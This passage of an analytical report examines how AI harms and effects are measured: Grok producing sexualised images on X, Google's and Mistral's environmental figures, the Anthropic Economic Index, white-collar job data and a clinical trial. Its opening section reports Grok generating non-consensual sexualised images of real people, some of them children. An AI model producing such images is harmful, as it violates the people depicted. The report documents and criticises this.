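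Most of the people shown probably had not agreed to the images. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and 95% of them were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. But only about a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image, so these percentages don't give the rate of non-consensual images.

Counting images also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one woman may appear in dozens of pictures. The images are outputs rather than outcomes, but publicly posting a sexualised picture of someone without her permission already wrongs her, so these outputs are much closer to harm than a worrying message to a chatbot is.

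### What xAI had tested and promised

xAI had published no test that could have predicted the episode. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, mentions an input filter against child sexual abuse material. But it gives the filter's error rates only for biology and chemistry, where the filter missed 3% and 0% of direct requests for restricted knowledge. The card includes no test of image editing and none of undressing adults.

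xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December, the second day of the CCDH's count. The framework covers malicious use, with a focus on weapons and large-scale violence, and loss of control over AI systems. It sets two numerical thresholds for releasing a model: it must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test. Grok could therefore produce millions of sexualised images without crossing either threshold.

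xAI also wrote in the framework that it monitors the public's interactions with Grok on X, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks of the kind the framework covers. The company could argue that sexualised images are not a risk of that kind. Even if they are, the framework does not define "rapidly", so it doesn't settle whether the ten days between the start of the CCDH's count and the first restriction were too long.

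Other documents addressed the harm through rules or pledges but did not measure it. xAI's terms of use already barred users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children. A later version of the Acceptable Use Policy explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". AI Forensics notes that xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which committed it to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

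xAI's newer model cards measure this harm only in part. The table of malicious-use tests in the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) covered chat refusals, misuse of agents and hidden malicious instructions. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model complied with 0.00% of requests in a child-safety test. This is somewhat reassuring, but the card does not give the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce no failures. The card also gives no separate figure for requests to undress adults in images, or for images that users actually made.

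### Public posts and private tools

Outsiders could count the images because Grok's replies on X were public by default. The Times got the total it needed as a denominator from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, rather than from xAI. Outsiders can't get a total for Grok's app or website, where users make images in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, but that collection cannot show how common such content is across all private conversations.

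Even public evidence can disappear before outsiders count it. By 15 January, only 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children that the CCDH had found were still accessible in posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Removing the images was right, but a count started that day would have missed about 70% of them.

Researchers' access to data also depends on the platform's owner. Musk's company sued the CCDH in 2023 over data the CCDH had collected from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching sexualised images on the platform.

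### Investigations and the EU ban

French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Over the next two weeks, Britain's media regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened their own, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until the end of 2026 and began an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

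The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before they introduce certain new features. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission had not announced the outcome of its investigation by 3 December 2026.

The DSA applies to such images only when someone shares them on a platform, as Seck and Maier (2026) explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. It could therefore cover Grok's posts on X but not pictures that users made and kept in the app. EU lawmakers closed part of this gap by adding a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves. They agreed on the ban in May 2026, and the amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU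 rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that are meant to create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general tools put on the market without "reasonable safety measures" against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). This part matters most for a chatbot like Grok, which has many other uses. Regulators will have to decide how often safety measures can fail and still count as reasonable, and they will need failure rates from repeated tests to do so.

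As the ban took effect, the Commission formally asked Google, Apple and Meta whether banned apps were available through their services. Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* notes that such requests do not imply a breach.

### Who tracks the harm now

No organisation appears to publish a regular estimate of how many sexualised images of real people Grok or its rivals produce. The OECD's monitor logs incidents from news coverage, so it can record a scandal but not whether the rate later rose or fell. The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, tracks one part of the problem over time. Reports of AI-generated material rose by 400% in the first half of 2025, according to Fox News' *Grok AI scandal sparks global alarm over child safety*, but that figure excludes images of adults and is not given as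 a share of any total.

xAI has a running count of its own. Fernández (2026), who handles government affairs for the company, told a US senator that it had sent over 135,000 reports to the national hotline for child sexual exploitation in 2025, and over 127,000 more by 22 April 2026. That is about three times as many per day. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and xAI did not supply the totals that would help to tell these apart.

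## Google's energy and water figures per prompt

Nobody outside Google can directly measure the energy used by the machines that run Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Few developers report environmental impacts when they release a model, so a measurement from Google's own data centres was welcome. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The electricity would run a television for just under nine seconds, and the water is about five drops.

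### What Google counted

Google's researchers measured the energy that Gemini's machines used over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts. The total includes the smaller models that rank answers and route prompts. The table gives the results for May 2025.

| Component | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 |
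| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by the chips. Google would have reported 0.10 Wh per prompt by that narrower method, using only its most efficient data centres, but it chose a boundary that made its figure 2.4 times larger. Boundaries and test conditions can make an even larger difference. Elsworth and colleagues cite two benchmarks of the same open model, a version of Llama 3.1, that differed sixfold in energy per prompt.

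Google left out users' devices and the outside networks that carry prompts to its data centres, because it does not control either. It left training to future work. The carbon figure includes a share of the emissions from making the chips and host machines, but not from constructing the data centre buildings.

The figure also covers only text prompts. Google gave no figure for generating images or video, or for agents, which may call a model many times to finish one task. A hypothetical agent that made 100 calls, each using as much energy as the median prompt, would use 24 Wh, though real calls may be much longer than a typical chat message.

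### Median and mean

Google also reported that, over the year to May 2025, the energy used by a median prompt fell by a factor of 33 and its carbon emissions by a factor of 44. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google white paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), gives the starting values as 7.91 Wh and 1.43 grams. Google attributes most of the energy saving, a factor of 23, to improvements in the models, and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

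Google's reported median is the average energy per prompt for one of its models. Google calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by that average, and chose the one that served the prompt in the middle of the ranking.

A median of this kind can change sharply when users move from one model to another. Suppose a large model uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one uses 0.2 Wh. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 49% to 51%, the median falls 25-fold, from 5 Wh to 0.2 Wh, while the mean falls by less than 4%, from 2.65 Wh to 2.55 Wh. Nothing suggests that Google's improvement came mostly from such a shift, but outsiders can't rule out that part of it did, because Google did not publish the mean or each model's share of prompts.

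Google chose the median because a few prompts use a great deal of energy, so the mean would misrepresent a typical user. The median is a good choice for describing one ordinary prompt, but calculating the total requires the mean. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and Alex de Vries-Gao, founder of the research company Digiconomist, objected that Google had compared its median with their averages.

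Google does not appear to have published a newer measurement. The April 2026 white paper repeats the old one, as does Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that accompanies its latest environmental report. In a footnote on that page, Google calls the result a "point-in-time analysis" that nobody has independently verified, and warns that it may change with new models and user behaviour. Gemini passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, so the figure now describes an older and smaller service.

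### A billion prompts

Google has not said how many prompts Gemini answers. As an illustration, suppose that it answers a billion a day and that each one uses 0.24 Wh:

0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 = 240 megawatt-hours a day

240 megawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 10 megawatts, drawn steadily.

The true figure for a billion prompts a day is probably higher than 10 megawatts, since the calculation uses a median where it should use a mean. But 10 megawatts is only about 0.2% of the electricity used by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used 43.6 million megawatt-hours in 2025, an average of nearly 5,000 megawatts, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. The rest runs Search, YouTube, cloud computing for other companies, the training of new models and everything else Google does, and outsiders can't tell how much of it is AI.

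### Carbon: whose electricity?

The carbon figure depends on which electricity a company counts. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grids where the machines run. Market-based accounting credits the company for clean electricity it has paid for, even if that electricity went into a different grid. Google used the market-based method, which gave 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2024, compared with 345 grams under the location-based method.

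Elsworth and colleagues published both factors, so anyone can redo the sum. Chips and host machines add 0.010 grams per prompt either way:

market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.03 g

location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g/kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.09 g.

Using location-based instead of market-based emission factors nearly triples the carbon per prompt. It affects the trend less, reducing the 44-fold improvement to roughly 35-fold when applied to both years.

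Ren and de Vries-Gao argued that Google should have used the location-based method instead of the market-based one. Google followed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for reporting corporate emissions, which recognises both methods. A company that pays for new wind farms deserves some credit, but its payments don't change what local power stations burn to serve a prompt when there is little wind.

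Alphabet's figures for Asia-Pacific show how much the two methods' results can differ. The company matched 100% of its worldwide electricity use in 2025 with renewable energy, but it could allocate renewable electricity to only 15% of its use in that region. It made up the difference by buying more renewable energy than it used elsewhere. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* explains that a proposed change to the Protocol would require companies to match their use hour by hour, and that Google has begun buying certificates that allow this.

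### Water: on site and at the power plant

Google counted only the water that evaporates at its data centres. It multiplied the energy per prompt, excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour. Power plants also use water for cooling and steam, and Ren accused Google of "hiding the critical information" by leaving that water out.

The omission is large. TechRadar cites a 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found that generating the electricity for US data centres in 2023 took about 12 times as much water as cooling them. If that ratio held for Gemini, a median prompt would use about 3.4 millilitres of water in total, or nearly 70 drops. Google's ratio may be quite different, because it depends on how the local power plants work.

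Google counted evaporated water because, it said, this best represents its effect on local supplies. That is a fair reason for the towns around its data centres, but it does not justify Google's comparison with an earlier estimate from Ren's work of up to 50 millilitres per response, because that estimate included water used off site. The estimate was also for GPT-3, a much older model. Google's prompts may still use much less water than Ren estimated for GPT-3, but not 190 times less when both figures count the same kinds of water use.

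### Why the total rose

Energy per prompt is an intensity, an amount per unit of activity. The effect on the climate depends on total energy use, which is the energy per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. If the energy per prompt fell to one thirty-third of its earlier level while the number of prompts rose 50-fold, Gemini would use about 50% more electricity. Lower costs may encourage some of that growth.

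Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) shows this for the whole company. The table combines figures from Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) and *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* by Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer.

| | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | +37% |
| Water consumption | +34%, to 10.9 billion gallons |
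| Emissions from operations, market-based | −2% |
| Emissions from the supply chain | +25% |
| Headline total emissions | +18% |

Google's headline emissions total was 81% above its 2019 level, according to ESG Dive, although Google aims to halve it by 2030. The supply chain causes about 80% of that total, and its emissions grew because Google bought more chips and servers and built more data centres. Making prompts more efficient does not reduce the emissions already caused by that construction. Brandt presents the fall in operational emissions as proof that Google can grow without emitting more, but operational emissions exclude the supply chain.

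Even the total depends on the method. Google leaves some purchases, such as certain food, out of its headline figure because it considers them peripheral or hard to influence. It also subtracts certificates for clean electricity and aviation fuel in its supply chain. Adding up the categories in the Ernst & Young review gives two larger totals.

| Way of counting 2025 emissions | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
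| Google's headline total, as Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reported it | about 14.5 |
| All reported categories, with market-based electricity | 18.8 |
| All reported categories, with location-based electricity | 31.2 |

Google's reviewed schedules for 2025 include both market-based and location-based emissions. A Kairos Fellowship critic's accusation in Computer Weekly that Google reports only market-based emissions is therefore overstated, at least for that year. It would be fair to object that Google uses the smaller, market-based figure in its headlines.

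Google also estimates that nine of its products, including Nest thermostats and fuel-saving routes in Google Maps, helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Brandt calls this roughly three times Google's own emissions, which is true only if the 14.5 million tonne figure is used for those emissions. The estimate depends on what each driver and thermostat owner would have done without the products. Ernst & Young did not review it, and most of the nine products have little to do with Gemini.

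### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

A month before Google published its figures, the French developer Mistral published results from a different approach, a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2. This kind of assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from the manufacture of its parts onwards. Mistral commissioned the consultancy Carbone 4 to carry out the study with support from ADEME, France's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. The table compares Google's paper with Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

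| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Reply of 400 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not given |
| Carbon | 0.03 g, market-based | 1.14 g, location-based |
| Water | 0.26 mL, on site | 45 mL, life-cycle |
| Training | Excluded | Included in a total of 20,400 tonnes of carbon and 281,000 cubic metres of water |
| Making the hardware | In the carbon figure | Included, partly by approximation |
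| Outside review | None | Resilio and Hubblo |

A Mistral reply appears to emit 38 times as much carbon as a Google prompt and to use over 170 times as much water. Both ratios fall to 12 or 13 with the location-based carbon figure and the rough estimate of total water above, so much of the apparent difference comes from accounting. The rest could reflect longer replies, a larger model, Google's better hardware or errors in the estimates.

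Mistral describes the 20,400 tonnes both as the footprint of training and as the impact "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether the total includes emissions from use. If it covers training alone, it equals the emissions from about 18 billion replies. A model that answered a billion prompts a day would emit that much in under three weeks, while a rarely used model might never do so. This is why Mistral wants developers to track the ratio of emissions from use to emissions over the whole life cycle, though it did not publish its own ratio.

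Google published its formulas, its measurement boundary and most of its conversion factors, so a reader can redo the carbon calculation and challenge the method, but has to trust Google's power readings and prompt counts. Mistral's reviewers examined the study itself, which gives some protection against errors and convenient assumptions, but the public summary has too little detail for anyone else to repeat the calculation.

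Outside review also has limits. Carbone 4 complains in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* that chip makers such as Nvidia release too little data on manufacturing, so its reviewers had to use approximations too. Ernst & Young gave only "limited assurance" on Alphabet's annual totals, meaning it found no sign of a major error in a review much less thorough than a full examination. It expressed no view on the rest of Google's environmental report.

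### What developers would need to publish

Sam Altman gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025. It looks close to Google's 0.24 Wh, but he did not explain what it covered, so the two can't be compared. Mistral AI proposes two mandatory figures, the total impact of training a model and the additional impact of each use. These would be a good start, but the disputes over Google's paper show that developers also need to publish:

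- the mean and the median energy per request, with typical lengths, separately for text, images, video and agent tasks;
- the number of requests and the total electricity used for AI;
- carbon by both the market-based and the location-based method;
- water used on site and at power plants, with on-site figures for each location;
- the footprint of training and hardware, including models that the developer never releases;
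- a boundary that stays the same from year to year, and an outside review of the per-request figures as well as the company's totals.

Google publishes its water use by site, which Trellis calls unusually transparent. The figures range from 1.3 billion gallons at Council Bluffs, Iowa, to about 50,000 gallons at Winschoten in the Netherlands. An average per prompt does not show this difference. Amazon reports 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour for its data centres, and PPC Land notes that the two companies are hard to compare because they don't share a measure. Dividing the water that Google's data centres consumed in 2025 by the electricity they used gives roughly 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, but Amazon may define its figure differently.

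Companies are unlikely to agree on a common measure unless regulators, large customers or shareholders insist. At Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting, shareholder proposals for more disclosure on climate plans, water and AI use all failed.

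## The Anthropic Economic Index: what usage data says about work

Google's figures cover the resources a prompt uses, but not what anyone gained from it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of the tasks people bring to Claude, probably has the most detailed figures on work from any developer. It doesn't measure whether those people became more productive, earned more or kept their jobs, though some journalists have reported it as if it did.

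### How Anthropic builds the index

Anthropic samples conversations with Claude, and an AI model sorts them so that researchers can study the totals without reading the text. The model matches each conversation to an occupational task in a US government database. A request to fix a bug, for example, counts as a programmer's task. Researchers can then add official data about the occupation, such as its median wage. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sample.

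The index's best-known measure separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. The user might ask Claude to translate a document, for example, or come back only to request changes, such as a more casual tone. It counts as augmentation if the user keeps working on the task with Claude, or wants to learn something or have work checked. In the January edition, augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service. Automation dominated in the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

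Since January, Anthropic has also had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each sampled conversation, including how long a person would have needed without AI and whether Claude completed the task, so Claude is grading its own work. Anthropic calls the answers a "leading indicator" of AI's economic effects. A leading indicator should predict later changes in output, wages or employment, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of whether these answers do.

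### The June 2026 edition

Each earlier edition relied on a sample from a single week. For the latest edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, so the results depend less on which week was chosen. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about taxes.

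The researchers also classified what each conversation produced, in ordinary chats and in Cowork, a Claude product for longer office tasks. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Personal conversations made up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

Claude conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, and users took 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like helping workers than displacing them, because the person stays involved. But the person's involvement is weak evidence, since a manager who spends an hour with Claude on a market analysis may be doing work that a junior analyst used to do.

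Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their conversations. Most reported gains in the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects.

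Anthropic warns that the survey does not represent the general population. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The survey also excluded infrequent users. TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı* cites experts who pointed out that such a survey misses the entry-level workers whom AI has replaced. The survey was likely to find optimism because its respondents still have jobs and like the product.

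### Tasks are not jobs

Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January edition as finding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. Anthropic had studied two million conversations, but none of them could show that someone had lost a job, because that person would usually be someone outside the conversation.

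Classifying a conversation as augmentation or automation does not show whether it displaced a worker. In the survey, about 27% of respondents said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. If one of them is a shop owner who drafts a contract with Claude over twenty messages, the conversation counts as augmentation, but a lawyer has lost a customer. A conversation in which a user hands over a whole translation counts as automation, but it can displace no one, because the user may never have intended to pay a translator. Anthropic also cannot tell for certain what job a user has, because it infers the occupation from the task.

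The split between automation and augmentation also depends on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. If writers moved from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, the index would record more automation even if they produced the same articles.

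Anthropic also cannot see what happens to an answer after the user copies it. The user might send a report straight to a client, spend two hours correcting it or discard it, and a rise in conversations about reports is consistent with any of these outcomes.

### Time savings that Claude estimates

To get from tasks to productivity, Anthropic needs to know how much time Claude saves. It relies on Claude's own estimate of how long each task would have taken without AI, and small errors in this estimate can matter a lot. Suppose Claude estimates that a task would have taken 60 minutes and the user finished it in 20. The estimated saving is

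60 − 20 = 40 minutes.

If the task would really have taken 40 minutes, the saving was only 20, so an estimate of the task's length that was 50% too high doubled the estimated saving. If the user also spent 15 minutes checking the answer after closing the chat, the real saving was five minutes.

Anthropic has lowered its productivity projections as it has learned more. It first estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which Claude failed. Through the API, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. Anthropic lowered the projection again, to between 0.6 and 0.8 points,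 after allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

A third of the original figure would still be a large effect on the economy, but all three numbers are projections that depend on Claude's estimates of the time saved and of its own success.

The index has no comparison group, which makes even its more modest findings hard to interpret. For the March edition, Anthropic studied a million conversations from one week in February. PPC Land reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after controlling for task, model and country. People may get better with practice, but those who kept getting poor answers may also have quit before six months, which alone would make the remaining users look more skilled.

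### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to check whether more activity leads to more output, because programmers leave a public record of both. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They combined this record with Microsoft's internal data on who had started using AI tools, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

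They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Developers who appeared not to use AI at the time would have been a poor comparison group, because many were probably using it privately. The table shows how much activity grew after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

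| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of code changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

With AI, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so counting commits alone would overstate the gain in output. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding when it is ready.

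They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what follows from this. If code and human effort both start at 1, then

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so any large further gain would have to come from faster review or more reviewers.

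More releases may not help users either. The researchers looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps but no increase in total app use in the three months after launch. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data.

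This is much stronger evidence about output than the index offers. However, developers chose when to adopt the tools, and a developer might have adopted one because they were about to start a big project. The researchers tested for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could measure quality only indirectly and could not see most of the software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be more or less useful. Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, so the results may not carry over to law or marketing.

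### The missing white-collar jobs

People care directly about employment, and official statistics track it well. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that retrains workers, projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward to the present. The trend implies about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

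The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level job postings was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. That comparison points towards AI, but the average includes the boom of 2021 and 2022, and if those industries over-hired juniors then, they would have cut back anyway.

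The size of the gap depends heavily on which trend is used. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses growth from 2015 to 2019 instead and finds twice as many missing jobs in February 2026. Part of the difference arises because it covers a somewhat larger group of industries. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so the two estimates do not come from rival groups. His 3 million missing jobs are about 8% of the jobs expected under the trend, which implies an expected total of about 37.5 million. The trend assumes growth of 1.9% a year. If the industries would have grown by 1.4% a year without AI, the gap would be about 1.1 million jobs smaller.

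Levanon argues that the cause is not temporary, because the gap is widening rather than narrowing. This is weak evidence, since the trend line rises by about 700,000 jobs a year and the gap will widen whenever employment stands still, whatever the reason. His better argument is that output in these industries kept growing while employment did not. Over-hiring in tech cannot explain most of the gap, because the information sector, which is closest to technology companies, is short of only 246,000 jobs.

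Economists at the Canadian bank RBC consider it too early to blame AI. They point out that US productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.8% in the latest quarter they had, compared with more than 3% when computers and the internet spread. The most recent job figures are also hard to reconcile with a steady decline. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led a rise in job openings in October 2026, though the overall hiring rate hardly moved.

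Anthropic has begun to study employment directly, using more than usage logs. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative, and that individual employees' output rose when they adopted new AI tools. Junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Employees could not keep up with the output, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This fits the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found. However, few employers resemble Anthropic, and the study does not compare it with a similar company that doesn't use AI.

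In November, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its business customers. Only two had cut jobs because of automation, but about two-thirds said they had hired less because of AI, and ten said they had hired more, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. If these customers are typical, layoff statistics will miss most of AI's effect on employment, as the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US argue. But one AI company's customers are not a representative sample of employers, and managers may blame AI for a hiring freeze they wanted anyway.

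Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation back RAISE US, one of the two organisations that produced the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs, according to TRT Haber. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the estimate, because a high estimate is bad publicity for AI but also makes the products look powerful.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic releases more data than most developers. Its public online dashboard shows Claude use by US state and by occupation, though in mid-November the dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update. With the June edition, the company began publishing separate monthly totals for conversations and the API. Economists can combine these data with wage or employment figures and check many of Anthropic's correlations.

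The conversations are private, for good reason, so outsiders cannot check whether the model sorted them correctly. No independent team appears to have reproduced the index from raw conversations or contradicted its main findings. Anthropic could invite outside researchers to label a sample under supervision and publish how often their labels matched the model's. This would require users' consent, which some would probably give.

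Researchers can measure AI use in programming without company logs. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million public commits by 170,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US at the time. Another team could repeat this with the same public data or a better classifier. The method is hard to extend to most other office work because most office workers do not publish their drafts.

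*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, also used a model to classify conversations under privacy rules. More than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans had nothing to do with work, and only about 4% concerned programming, while computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of Claude use. The categories and products differ, but the gap is too large for either company's users to represent everyone who uses AI. OpenAI's study also did not measure what happened to users' output or pay.

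### Why the data is still worth publishing

No public statistic appears to record how people use AI task by task. Government surveys can show that a company employs fewer paralegals, but not that its lawyers now draft contracts with a chatbot. Work Shift reported in March 2026 that the White House wanted to track how AI affects job tasks, which suggests that officials consider existing data inadequate. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* identifies similar gaps in data on jobs that new technologies create.

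Until governments fill those gaps, company logs are the best way to see which tasks people are using AI for. If the index showed that use for bookkeeping had tripled, economists would know to look for effects on bookkeepers' jobs and pay. They would lose that guidance if a company stopped publishing because its data can't establish how AI affects jobs.

Anthropic already links survey answers to usage, so it could also easily make the index more informative by asking a random sample of users a week later whether they used Claude's answer and how long they spent correcting it. To measure effects on pay and employment, researchers would need employers' records and a comparison group, like the doctors or pupils in some trials who are not given access to an AI tool.

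## Medical and teaching trials: testing claimed benefits

Randomised trials can show whether a tool helped anyone, which usage records like those behind the Anthropic Economic Index can't. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians or pupils get the tool, so the groups should be alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as motivation. The results from the group without the tool can then be used to estimate how the other group would have done without it.

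Researchers often randomise whole classes, or clinicians with all their patients, because a clinician who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients treated without it. Randomising groups makes a trial less informative than its number of participants suggests. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so 1,763 pupils in 48 classes provide much less information than 1,763 pupils assigned individually.

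### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one year of supervised practice. During a visit, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge but may overrule.

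*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025, though the two groups it describes add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool, and 57 worked with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

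Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculated that the tool averted one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% of the patients' answers were missing. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

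In visits without the tool, the doctors found a treatment error more than half the time, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered were not feeling better. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician prescribes. Errors are therefore a proxy for the outcome, recovery, and a large drop in errors can leave recovery almost unchanged. The study was also too small to reliably detect a real fall in that share from 4.3% to 3.8%. That would take about 24,000 answers per group, and Korom and colleagues had fewer than 8,000.

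The doctors rated errors from the visit notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Ratings by OpenAI's models showed a larger fall in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%, but they may have been biased towards the kind of notes that another OpenAI model had prompted clinicians to write.

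### A second trial at Penda

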